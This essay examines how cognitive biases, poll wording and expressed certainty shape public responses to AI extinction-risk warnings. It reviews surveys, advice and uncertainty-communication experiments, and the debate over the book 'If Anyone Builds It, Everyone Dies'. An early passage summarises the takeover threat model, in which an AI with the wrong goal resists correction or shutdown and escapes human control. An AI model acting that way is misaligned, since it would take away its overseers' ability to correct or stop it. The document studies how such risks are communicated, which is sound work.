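# How cognitive biases affect public reception of AI risk arguments, and what that means for framing them

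## The argument for fitting AI warnings to human psychology

An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or a comparable catastrophe. Researchers, campaigners and some heads of AI companies make such arguments in public. Some of them suspect that audiences reject the arguments, or agree and then forget them, for reasons that have little to do with whether the arguments are sound. Most of the possible reasons come from the psychology of judgment, which studies how people estimate risks and weigh evidence. The field also offers plenty of advice on how to word a warning.

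The argument for AI risk is roughly that AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. They train these systems instead of programming them rule by rule, and nobody can yet reliably check which goals the training has instilled. A system with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, because either would keep it from that goal. If it were also better than its makers at planning, persuading and breaking into computers, it might succeed, and people could then lose control for good or die out. Critics dispute several of these steps, and rejecting the conclusion after examining them is not in itself a psychological mistake.

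### Wide agreement, low priority

Most Americans agree, at least somewhat, that AI could endanger humanity when pollsters ask them. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll release dated September 30, reported that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

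Even larger majorities support regulation. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, and eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping it under human control. Halting AI is less popular. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its own September poll as showing that people wanted to slow development but not stop it.

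Yet few voters rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% said humanity would likely go extinct because of AI and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. About nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a 2026 slide deck from the Democratic-aligned polling firm Blue Rose Research, placed AI 29th of 39 issues, although no other issue had gained as much importance in a year.

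Even fewer people take action. SmarterArticles reports that around 300 people attended a London protest in February 2026 that the campaign group PauseAI called the largest yet on AI safety. The same article treats AI's absence from Gallup's March 2026 list of sixteen domestic worries as significant. That is weak evidence, because Gallup drew up the list and respondents could not rate a worry that wasn't on it.

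People also seem to see AI as a greater threat to society than to themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They found that 48.6% rated AI as very or extremely risky for society, while 24.1% rated it that risky for themselves. There is a similar gap for jobs. In an earlier Quinnipiac University poll from March, released as *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 30% of employed people were concerned about their own. Neither survey made this comparison for extinction, which would affect everyone, so the gap is at most a hint of how people think about that risk.

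### How question wording moves the numbers

Explaining the gap between assent and priority first requires knowing how solid the assent is. Besides the Yahoo poll, YouGov has asked about the subject in several ways. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. In early 2026, YouGov also asked about concern that "a technology" will do so, and YouGov (2025) had 1,128 citizens pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. Public First, polling for Politico, had respondents choose among grades of risk. The answers range from 16% to 73%.

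| What respondents said | When | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University |
| See at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% | SmarterArticles |
| Call it likely that AI will destroy humanity | October 2025 | 53% | SmarterArticles |
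| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | March–April 2026 | 45% | YouGov |
| Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | Early 2026 | 41% | YouGov |
| Call it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI (registered voters) | May–June 2026 | 27% | Jain |
| Pick robots or AI among up to three likeliest causes of extinction | August 2025 | 16% | YouGov |

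The polls also differ in date and sample, so wording does not explain the whole spread, but some of its effects are clear. "Could potentially threaten" sets a lower bar than "will cause the end." YouGov offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, while Quinnipiac's figures leave only 2% without an opinion. The Politico figure depends on the cutoff. In that poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which adds up to 63%, or 37% without the moderate group. Headlines tend to drop these distinctions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes even people who saw a moderate risk as afraid, while The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) uses the weaker verb "see."

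In the bottom row of the table, where respondents chose from a list of threats, nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%) were each chosen more often than AI. A respondent can be sincerely concerned about AI and still rank other threats above it.

The word "concerned" can mean that someone thinks the outcome is probable enough to worry about, or only that it would be very bad if it happened. Some of the agreement also seems weak. Android Central noted that 61% of respondents in the Yahoo poll thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% of the sample thought it likely both that AI would outgrow human control and that it would never outthink people. These views are not strictly contradictory, but they are hard to reconcile. Many people who choose "somewhat likely" may mean that something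 is conceivable, not that they expect it to happen.

A trend can be measured only by repeating the same question. SmarterArticles reads the 63% in the Politico poll as a rise that followed an AI researcher's public resignation in September 2026, but the October 2025 poll had asked something different. YouGov's concern question is a better guide because it was repeated. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults and found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In spring 2026 the figures were 18% and 27%, so the total had barely changed despite three years of startling progress in AI. Concern has since risen among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, puts concern at 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and at 44% among conservatives, compared with 45% in 2023. YouGov's *Many Americans expect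 big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar split that month, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. A year earlier, Eom and colleagues had found almost no party difference on risk to society, though their question was worded differently.

### Four outcomes, and how to test for them

A message about AI risk can change four things:

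- belief in the risk, meaning how probable a person thinks the catastrophe is;
- worry, meaning how much the thought troubles them;
- support for a policy;
- action, such as voting on the issue, giving money, writing to a legislator or turning up at a march.

Success on one of these is poor evidence of success on another. The voters Jain describes hold the belief but don't give it priority. Support for policy can also be much more common than belief. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 75% wanted AI more regulated, while 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 18% about the end of the human race. Someone who wants regulation because of deepfakes may dismiss the idea of extinction.

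Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think about, as distinct from what they say when asked about it. The 6% in Jain's poll comes close to measuring salience, but the 73% in Quinnipiac's does not, because the interviewer had just raised the subject. A campaign could therefore persuade most of its audience without raising the issue's salience, and elected officials have little reason to act on opinions that don't affect how people vote.

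Claims about which message works rest on several kinds of test. In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see either a message or something unrelated, then compare the groups' answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than sampling error comes from the message. The finding covers only the outcome they measured, usually a few minutes after exposure. In a before-and-after survey, researchers question people before and after they see a message. This can detect a change, but without a comparison group it cannot separate the message's effect from that of news in the meantime, or from respondents' guesses about what the researcher hopes to hear. In a dial test, viewers turn a dial as they watch to record how much they like each moment, but they can like a line without believing it. In a MaxDiff survey, people repeatedly pick the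 most and least compelling items from small sets. This yields only relative rankings, so the top-ranked message may still persuade nobody.

Even a well-designed experiment can't show whether a message changes people's views of AI risk if it measures a different outcome. Blue Rose Research pooled in-survey experiments on more than a thousand short videos and concluded that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. That result is useful to a party strategist, but it doesn't show whether any viewer came to think AI more dangerous.

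### The four premises

The argument for fitting AI warnings to human psychology uses three more terms. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually works but fails in predictable ways. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good reasoning. Anyone who calls a judgment biased has to name the standard, because otherwise they are only disparaging a view they disagree with. Framing is choosing which true aspects of a matter to put first and how to word them.

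The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated framing in 1981 by asking people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One program had a guaranteed result, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the guaranteed program as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When they described it as one under which 400 people would die, 22% did. Two descriptions of the same outcome should lead to the same choice, but for many people they didn't.

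With those terms in place, the argument has four premises:

1. Audiences depart from good reasoning in predictable ways.
2. These departures change how people receive AI risk messages.
3. Some truthful framings reduce the distortion.
4. Advocates may permissibly use those framings.

If all four hold, an advocate who ignores psychology makes true warnings less effective than they could be. If the third is false, the first two may still explain why warnings fail, but they don't show how to write better ones.

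Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early case for premises 1 and 2 in a 2008 chapter, "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks." He reviews laboratory findings, including overconfidence and the habit of judging an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind, and argues that the same errors will distort thinking about threats to the whole species. He was writing mainly for people who study such threats, about their own judgment, and the experiments he cites did not use AI warnings. The step from premise 1 to premise 2 was therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. Later users of his list have not always heeded his closing caution that anyone who accuses an opponent of a psychological error should first show that the opponent has the facts wrong.

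*Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (Wiggins, 2026) applies the second premise to AI. Wiggins, who writes about the psychology of investing, imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone at some point in the next 50 years, and supposes that most people would hold off on using it. Yet a safety researcher at Anthropic has put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and development continues. Wiggins attributes the difference to the affect heuristic, which is judging a risk by the feelings it provokes. "Nuclear" makes people think of bombs and meltdowns, while many people think of AI as something that helps with everyday chores. Wiggins therefore predicts that bland probabilities will do little to make people fear AI, but that a long power outage caused by AI might do a lot.

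The essay offers no experiment, and Premise 2 does not establish whether the public is too calm or too alarmed about AI. If dread makes people overrate the danger of nuclear power, as in the essay's own example, images from films could make them overrate the danger of AI in the same way.

The polling puzzle also doesn't prove that a bias is at work. A voter may think extinction is likely but far off, believe that no politician can prevent it, or have said "likely" without much conviction. Any of these would produce Jain's figures. Telling these explanations apart requires experiments that vary an AI message and hold everything else constant.

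Premise 3 is hard to test. An experiment can show that a framing raised concern, but more concern means less distortion only if people were too unconcerned to begin with, and experts disagree widely about how probable the catastrophe is. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by checking whether people react differently to two equivalent descriptions of the same risk, as Tversky and Kahneman did, and then looking for a presentation that narrows the difference. This does not require an agreed probability. It is also a stricter aim than persuasion, which does not require truth. For example, Blue Rose Research's deck includes a sample script with the claim that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, and a test of how much a video changes votes does not measure whether that claim is accurate.

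The fourth premise is moral, and polls cannot settle it. A message fitted to people's mental shortcuts might bypass their judgment instead of informing it. But every warning has a frame. Advocates choose one whether they write that AI will kill everyone or that there is a 10% chance it will.

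## Why claims of certainty may be discounted

People who think AI is dangerous disagree about how much certainty to express. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some readers who share much of their worry thought the title was overconfident and expected it to make the cause less credible.

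That expectation assumes that people give a claim less credence because the speaker states it without exception or doubt. "Absolutism discounting" is a working label for this effect, not an established term in psychology. The closest research is on confident advisers, courtroom witnesses and scientists who admit what they don't know, and its results are mixed.

### Other reasons to reject the same sentence

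Someone who is unmoved by "everyone dies" may be reacting to something other than the claim's certainty. A listener who already thought the danger wildly improbable (a low prior) would be unmoved by "there is a serious chance" too, and so might a listener who hates the conclusion.

Reactance is harder to tell apart, because it does depend on wording. The psychologist Jack Brehm used the term in 1966 for the urge to resist when someone seems to be taking away one's freedom to choose. Researchers usually measure it as a mixture of anger and hostile thoughts about the message. Pressure provokes it, and a message can apply pressure without claiming certainty, as in "you must take this possibility seriously." "I am sure of this, but make up your own mind" expresses certainty but leaves the reader free to disagree.

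Absolutism discounting occurs only if a speaker's absolute phrasing leaves a listener less convinced of the danger than a less absolute version of the same case would have. A listener who gives "everyone will die" less credence than "most people will die" is following the rules of probability, because the first outcome includes the second. That lower credence does not show that the listener is less convinced of the danger. For example, a reader could put 5% on the book's title being literally true and still finish the book thinking a catastrophe more likely than not.

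### How certainty could cost a speaker belief

An absolute claim is easy to refute because one exception is enough. A listener told that everyone will die can look for possible survivors, such as a few people the AI keeps as pets or a few who hold out underground. Such exceptions would make the claim false but leave almost all of the danger in place, so a listener who then dismisses the risk has made a logical mistake.

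Certainty may also make the speaker look badly calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Hardly anyone could justify 100% confidence about a superintelligence that does not exist yet, so a listener may wonder how the speaker could know and conclude that the speaker's confidence doesn't follow the evidence. Something similar happens with eyewitnesses. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Lebensfeld describes evidence that a poor view of the event hurts the credibility of highly confident witnesses more than that of moderately confident ones.

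The claim may also be too far from what the listener already thinks. According to social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961, people have a range of positions they find acceptable and a range they reject, and a message in the second range moves them little or not at all. Where the second range begins seems to depend on the speaker. In a 1966 experiment, Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko had students read an essay claiming that people need a certain number of hours of sleep a night, from eight down to none. Opinions moved most at one hour when the essay came from a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and at three when it came from a YMCA director. Both are extraordinary claims, so distance alone doesn't prevent a claim from persuading people. Distance also depends on what someone claims rather than how sure they are. Few people will find "AI will certainly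 eliminate some jobs" far-fetched, for example.

### Confident advisers and mistaken witnesses

Much of the evidence suggests that people favor confident speakers. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought that adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they also credited the adviser with more correct calls. The researchers attributed this to a confidence heuristic, a shortcut in which people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge.

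Confidence can make a speaker less credible once the speaker has visibly got something wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on this, which Jarrett (2007) summarizes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read versions of a trial transcript. They believed a witness who was absolutely sure more than one who admitted doubt, but if the witness had made a mistake about when a thief left the room, they believed the confident one less. In the other, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They favored the confident witness at first, then the unsure one after learning that both had been wrong about something else they did that day. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people treat confidence as a sign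 of accuracy only until they have evidence of how well the two match.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) showed in *Cheap talk and credibility* that the two sets of findings fit together. They controlled how much participants could learn about an adviser's accuracy. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, saw an adviser's estimate with a confidence level attached, and could then revise their guesses. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure on average and unconfident ones about 30%. In the first study, 184 participants learned the correct answer for the first five of ten photographs. They rated confident advisers less credible than unconfident ones if the advisers had been wrong about all five (2.23 against 2.84), and slightly more credible if the advisers had been right.

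In the second study, which had 377 participants, those who got no feedback moved 93% of the way toward a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way toward an unconfident one's, regardless of whether the adviser was right. Others could buy feedback with a lottery ticket, but having a confident adviser made them less inclined to check. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one.

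Listeners can't get free feedback on an extinction warning, because nobody would be alive to confirm that it was correct. These results suggest that this should help a confident speaker. But listeners can check the same speaker on smaller matters, and they may remember other people's failed predictions of doom. Advisers in the experiments also had an advantage, because Sah and colleagues told participants that the adviser had seen a full-body picture and so had better information than they did. Many people who hear about AI risk doubt that the speaker knows more than they do.

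Confidence may also make a speaker seem less expert to some people. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless it seemed possible for a forecaster to be sure. If this carries over to AI, a flat claim of certainty could impress a general audience but annoy scientists, who would want to hear why anyone could be so sure.

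### Hedging without losing trust

Whether doubt also counts against a speaker depends heavily on how the speaker expresses it. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants who forecast uncertain events with an adviser's help. Participants liked advisers who seemed confident better than advisers who said they were "not sure." But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one event "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they leaned toward the one whose advice was uncertain. Participants did dislike it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably," according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

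Gaertig and Simmons then tested whether people follow uncertain advice, not just whether they like the adviser. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…* (2023), 17,615 people in 12 studies predicted things such as sports scores and COVID-19 deaths, and could earn money for accuracy. Some saw only a best guess, for instance that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, the range made people somewhat more likely to take the advice, though the difference was not always statistically significant. This finding applies only partly to AI warnings, because the researchers could calculate their ranges from past games or betting odds, and there is no record of past superintelligences to calculate from.

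Vague statements of uncertainty lower trust in a figure more than numerical ranges do. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which 4,249 people read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global temperature. Some texts gave only a figure, some added a range, and some added a remark that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the four experiments combined, the remark lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the range lowered it by 0.15. The remark lowered trust in the source by 0.21, and the range lowered it by 0.03. In a further test with 1,531 readers of the live BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians.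 *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a later pair of studies, also found that a vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the information more than a range did, but its effect on trust in the source was inconsistent.

These studies tested measured facts about the present, whereas an advocate's estimate of extinction risk is a judgment about the future. The broader literature also finds little effect. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the 28 found no effect individually. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles. It found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by a trivial 0.09 standard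 deviations and did not significantly change attitudes, while reporting disagreement among experts had an effect of −0.12. The finding on disagreement matters for AI because experts disagree widely about the risk.

A larger problem with using this work to judge a title like *Everyone Dies* is that the comparison texts differed from study to study. Dries and colleagues noticed that some asserted certainty, while others just left uncertainty out. Few readers would take a plain statement like "Unemployment fell by 116,000" as a claim of infallibility. An experiment that compares it with a hedged version tests whether admitting doubt hurts a message's reception, but not whether insisting that there is no doubt does.

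An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, tested this with 600 people reading about COVID-19 vaccines and 1,001 reading about extreme weather. Admitting uncertainty raised readers' trust when the evidence went against what they already believed, and lowered it when the evidence agreed with them. An advocate seeking trust would then do best to admit uncertainty to skeptics but not to supporters, although adjusting one's stated confidence to suit the audience is hard to reconcile with honesty. More trust also does not guarantee more belief, since the effects on trust in these experiments seemed to be independent of the effects on what people believed afterward.

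Sounding certain most clearly damages trust later, when the facts change. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2020 experiment in which 328 British adults imagined a government announcement about a new vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. The rest read that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data allowed nothing more precise, and that it would hopefully drive down infections. At first, both groups trusted the speaker equally. After everyone learned that the real figure was nearer 40%, the group that had read the confident version trusted the speaker less than the other group did, by 0.34 standard deviations. However, the confident version did not claim complete certainty, and the two versions differed in several phrases.

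### Pressure and irritation

Most research on forceful language concerns orders, though it is sometimes cited as evidence against strong claims. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, compared messages that threatened people's freedom to choose with milder ones. Threatening language was modestly associated with more reactance, or irritation at the threat, with a correlation of 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Whether that irritation makes the messages less persuasive is less settled. Earlier results conflicted, which is partly why Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) conducted their own meta-analysis of health messages, *Words that trigger*, with 10,658 participants.

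A message can annoy some people and still persuade on balance. Several studies had suggested that telling conservatives how many climate scientists agree about climate change provokes reactance. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found that such messages had a small positive effect on climate attitudes overall.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is not an order to the reader. The book's demand that the world stop building superintelligence is closer to one, but a hostile reaction to that demand would not reveal much about how people respond to the certainty of the title.

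### When discounting is rational

If listeners do discount absolute claims about AI, whether that is a cognitive bias depends on the standard used to judge it. The obvious standard is Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. A small example shows that the rule can require a discount.

A listener starts out thinking there is a 0.2 probability that the risk is real, which is odds of 1 to 4. A speaker then says either "catastrophe is certain" or "there is a serious chance of catastrophe." Speakers come in two kinds. Careful speakers adjust their words to the facts:

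- If the risk is real, they say "certain" with probability 0.5 and "serious chance" with probability 0.4.
- If it isn't, they say "certain" with probability 0.02 and "serious chance" with probability 0.1.

Otherwise they say something milder. Overclaimers say "certain" with probability 0.8 and "serious chance" with probability 0.1, whether or not the risk is real. The listener cannot tell which kind of speaker they are hearing, but has some idea how common each kind is.

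Suppose 60% of speakers overclaim, saying "certain" 80% of the time whether or not the risk is real. The other 40% say it 50% of the time if the risk is real and 2% of the time if it isn't. The chance of hearing "certain" is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68 if the risk is real, and 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.488 if it isn't, so the word is only about 1.39 times as likely if the risk is real. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by that ratio, so odds of 0.25 (a probability of 0.2) become about 0.35 (a probability of about 0.26).

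For "serious chance" the two figures are 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22 and 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10. Their ratio is 2.2, which brings the listener's estimate to about 0.35. The weaker phrase moves the listener further than "certain" does because overclaimers seldom use it. About 91% of speakers who say "certain" are overclaimers, and their use of the word carries no information.

With fewer overclaimers the order reverses:

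| Share of speakers who overclaim | Belief after "certain" | Belief after "serious chance" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 18% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 60% | 0.26 | 0.35 |

With these invented numbers, the two wordings are equally persuasive when about 18% of speakers overclaim. Above that, the cautious phrase is more persuasive. The exact threshold is arbitrary, but the example shows how the confidence heuristic and the discount could both be sensible. A patient listening to a doctor may assume that overclaiming is rare, while someone who has sat through years of technology hype may assume that it is the norm.

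The listener may still misjudge how many speakers overclaim. Someone who lumps AI researchers together with doomsday preachers may have that share badly wrong, and showing this would justify calling the listener biased. In the example, belief never drops below the starting 0.2, however many speakers overclaim, because a worthless signal leaves the odds unchanged. If a flat warning made people less worried than they were before hearing it, discounting alone could not explain the drop, and another cause, such as reactance, would have to be involved.

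### The argument over the book title

In *The title is reasonable*, the LessWrong writer Raemon sorts the complaints about the book into three. One is that the authors exaggerated. Another is that they are wildly overconfident and will pay for it in credibility, along with everyone associated with them. The last is that an eye-catching, simplified claim will crowd out more accurate ones. (LessWrong is an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place.)

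Raemon rejects the charge of exaggeration because Yudkowsky and Soares have written consistently for years that they believe what the title says. That is a good answer to an accusation of dishonesty, but it doesn't help with calibration, because overclaimers can be sincere. In the worked example, "certain" is uninformative because overclaimers would have said it either way.

Raemon is less confident in the title's claim than its authors are, but sees no obvious error in their reasoning and points out that the claim is narrower than it sounds. In the title, "it" means an AI able to defeat humanity, built with something like today's methods and understanding. A reader can accept the book's thesis and still expect researchers to learn in time how to inspect and predict such systems, or companies to stop before building one. The book also gives readers room to reject some of its arguments. In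 reply to the idea that an AI might keep people as pets, it notes that humans keep dogs and not wolves, and asks readers to imagine the equivalent change in people.

All of this is in the book, but people who see only the cover get the absolute sentence without its conditions. If they discount it, that affects whether they read further. Raemon also regrets that the book leaves out one of the main reasons for its authors' confidence, which is that they tried and failed to work out how to design an AI that would accept correction. Palmeira and Heath's results suggest that reflective readers would especially want reasons of that kind.

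The authors have said that the title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude." In online material that Raemon quotes, they compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. People do talk like this, and nobody replies that a miracle cure is possible. But the friend already accepts that poison kills, whereas people disagree about whether AI is deadly. A listener who doubts that it is has less reason to read the title charitably.

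Raemon imagines a 1950s book called *Nuclear War Would Kill Us All*. Its title would probably have been false, and correcting it would have been useful, but the correction would hardly have changed what anyone should do. This is the right response to a reader who stops at the first counterexample, but it doesn't show how many readers do. The critics predict a loss of credibility and Raemon defends the authors' reasoning, but neither side has measured how readers react.

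Raemon sympathizes most with the complaint about crowding out, but thinks the pull toward assuming everything will be fine is just as real as the pull toward sensationalism. Raemon suggests that anyone who believes "everyone probably dies but it's hard to know" should argue for that in public.

### Soares's case for speaking plainly

A few months before the book came out, Soares argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that timidity was the larger danger. He wrote that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so people who sound ashamed of a belief teach others to treat it as shameful. He described a dinner where he had urged the other guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that superintelligence would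 wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

His main evidence is the response to advance copies of the book. Of seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He acknowledges that this evidence is selective, since cold emails to celebrities mostly went unanswered and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. A bigger limitation is that the endorsers read a whole book by two particular authors, and nobody sent a matched group a more hedged version. The praise can therefore show that a blunt book can be well received, but not that bluntness caused the good reception.

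Soares has the same difficulty with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped write it concluded from the veto that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, and that asking for annual reports about a technology that might kill everyone looked fishy. He concedes that the veto fits both views. The friend was later surprised by the book's endorsements, but remained unsure whether a bolder bill would have done better.

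By courage, Soares means naming the real worry in plain words, not making absolute claims. He accepts that a speaker who seems arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash. In one of his model sentences, the speaker tells the listener that they think AI is the listener's most likely cause of death. This is blunt and alarming but leaves room for doubt. It broadly fits Gaertig and Simmons's 2018 finding that advisers benefited from a confident manner but not from false certainty.

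One commenter on the post, who does not believe that everyone dies if anyone builds it, agreed that people should state what they do believe without embarrassment, even if it's only that the threat is real and neglected. Another thought speakers shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when their audience doesn't find it obvious, because listeners then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to pretend a belief was obvious. A third commenter noticed that Soares's good examples were in the first person, while the bad ones ("we can all agree…") presumed the listener's consent. That observation is about pressure on the listener, so it fits the research on reactance better than the research on certainty.

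Hedging too far may also backfire. Many people have learned to ignore arguments of the form "the chance is tiny, but the stakes are enormous," which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Soares agreed that such arguments do damage when they come from people who think the danger is substantial. An audience may well respond very differently to "a serious chance" than to "a small chance, but imagine if it happened," even though both are hedged.

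### What happened at Harvard

One study did test the book's argument on an audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the last 13 minutes went to the audience. Around 180 people came, and 89 completed identical anonymous surveys before and after the event.

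The survey asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this may overstate the change, because respondents chose among seven ranges and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

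People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing. The expert row reflects two people lowering their estimates, which could easily be chance. The pattern in the other rows is more reliable, but people rated their own familiarity, and only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much they thought they had known. Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among those who had heard only a little.

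So a speaker known for an absolute claim did not drive this audience away from it. But the people most likely to be put off by a title like that had probably stayed at home, and those who came already put the risk at 50% on average, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People who had just listened to Soares may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, and there was no comparison group. The main limitation is that everyone heard the same talk, so the survey cannot separate the effect of his certainty from that of his arguments, his manner or Kestin's questions. An audience may also respond differently to a case when it hears the other side, as this one did from Kestin.

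### An experiment that varies only certainty

None of the studies above isolates the effect of certainty on belief in AI risk. Swapping "will" for "might" is not enough to isolate it, because the swap also changes the probability the speaker asserts. A listener who believes every word should be more worried by "will." If the hedged version still left people more convinced of the danger, that would be good evidence that they discount claims of certainty. If it left them less convinced, there might be no discount, or one too small to cancel the difference in content.

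A good experiment would therefore randomly assign people to read versions of a warning that differ in only one sentence, with the same speaker, arguments, length and proposed remedy. One version would say that there is no doubt superintelligence built with current methods will kill everyone. The others would say that the speaker puts the chance at 95%, or at 50%, or considers it serious. Comparing "no doubt" with 95% comes closest to isolating the effect of absolute wording, because the stated probabilities are nearly equal. A control group that read about something unrelated would show whether any version made people less worried than no warning at all.

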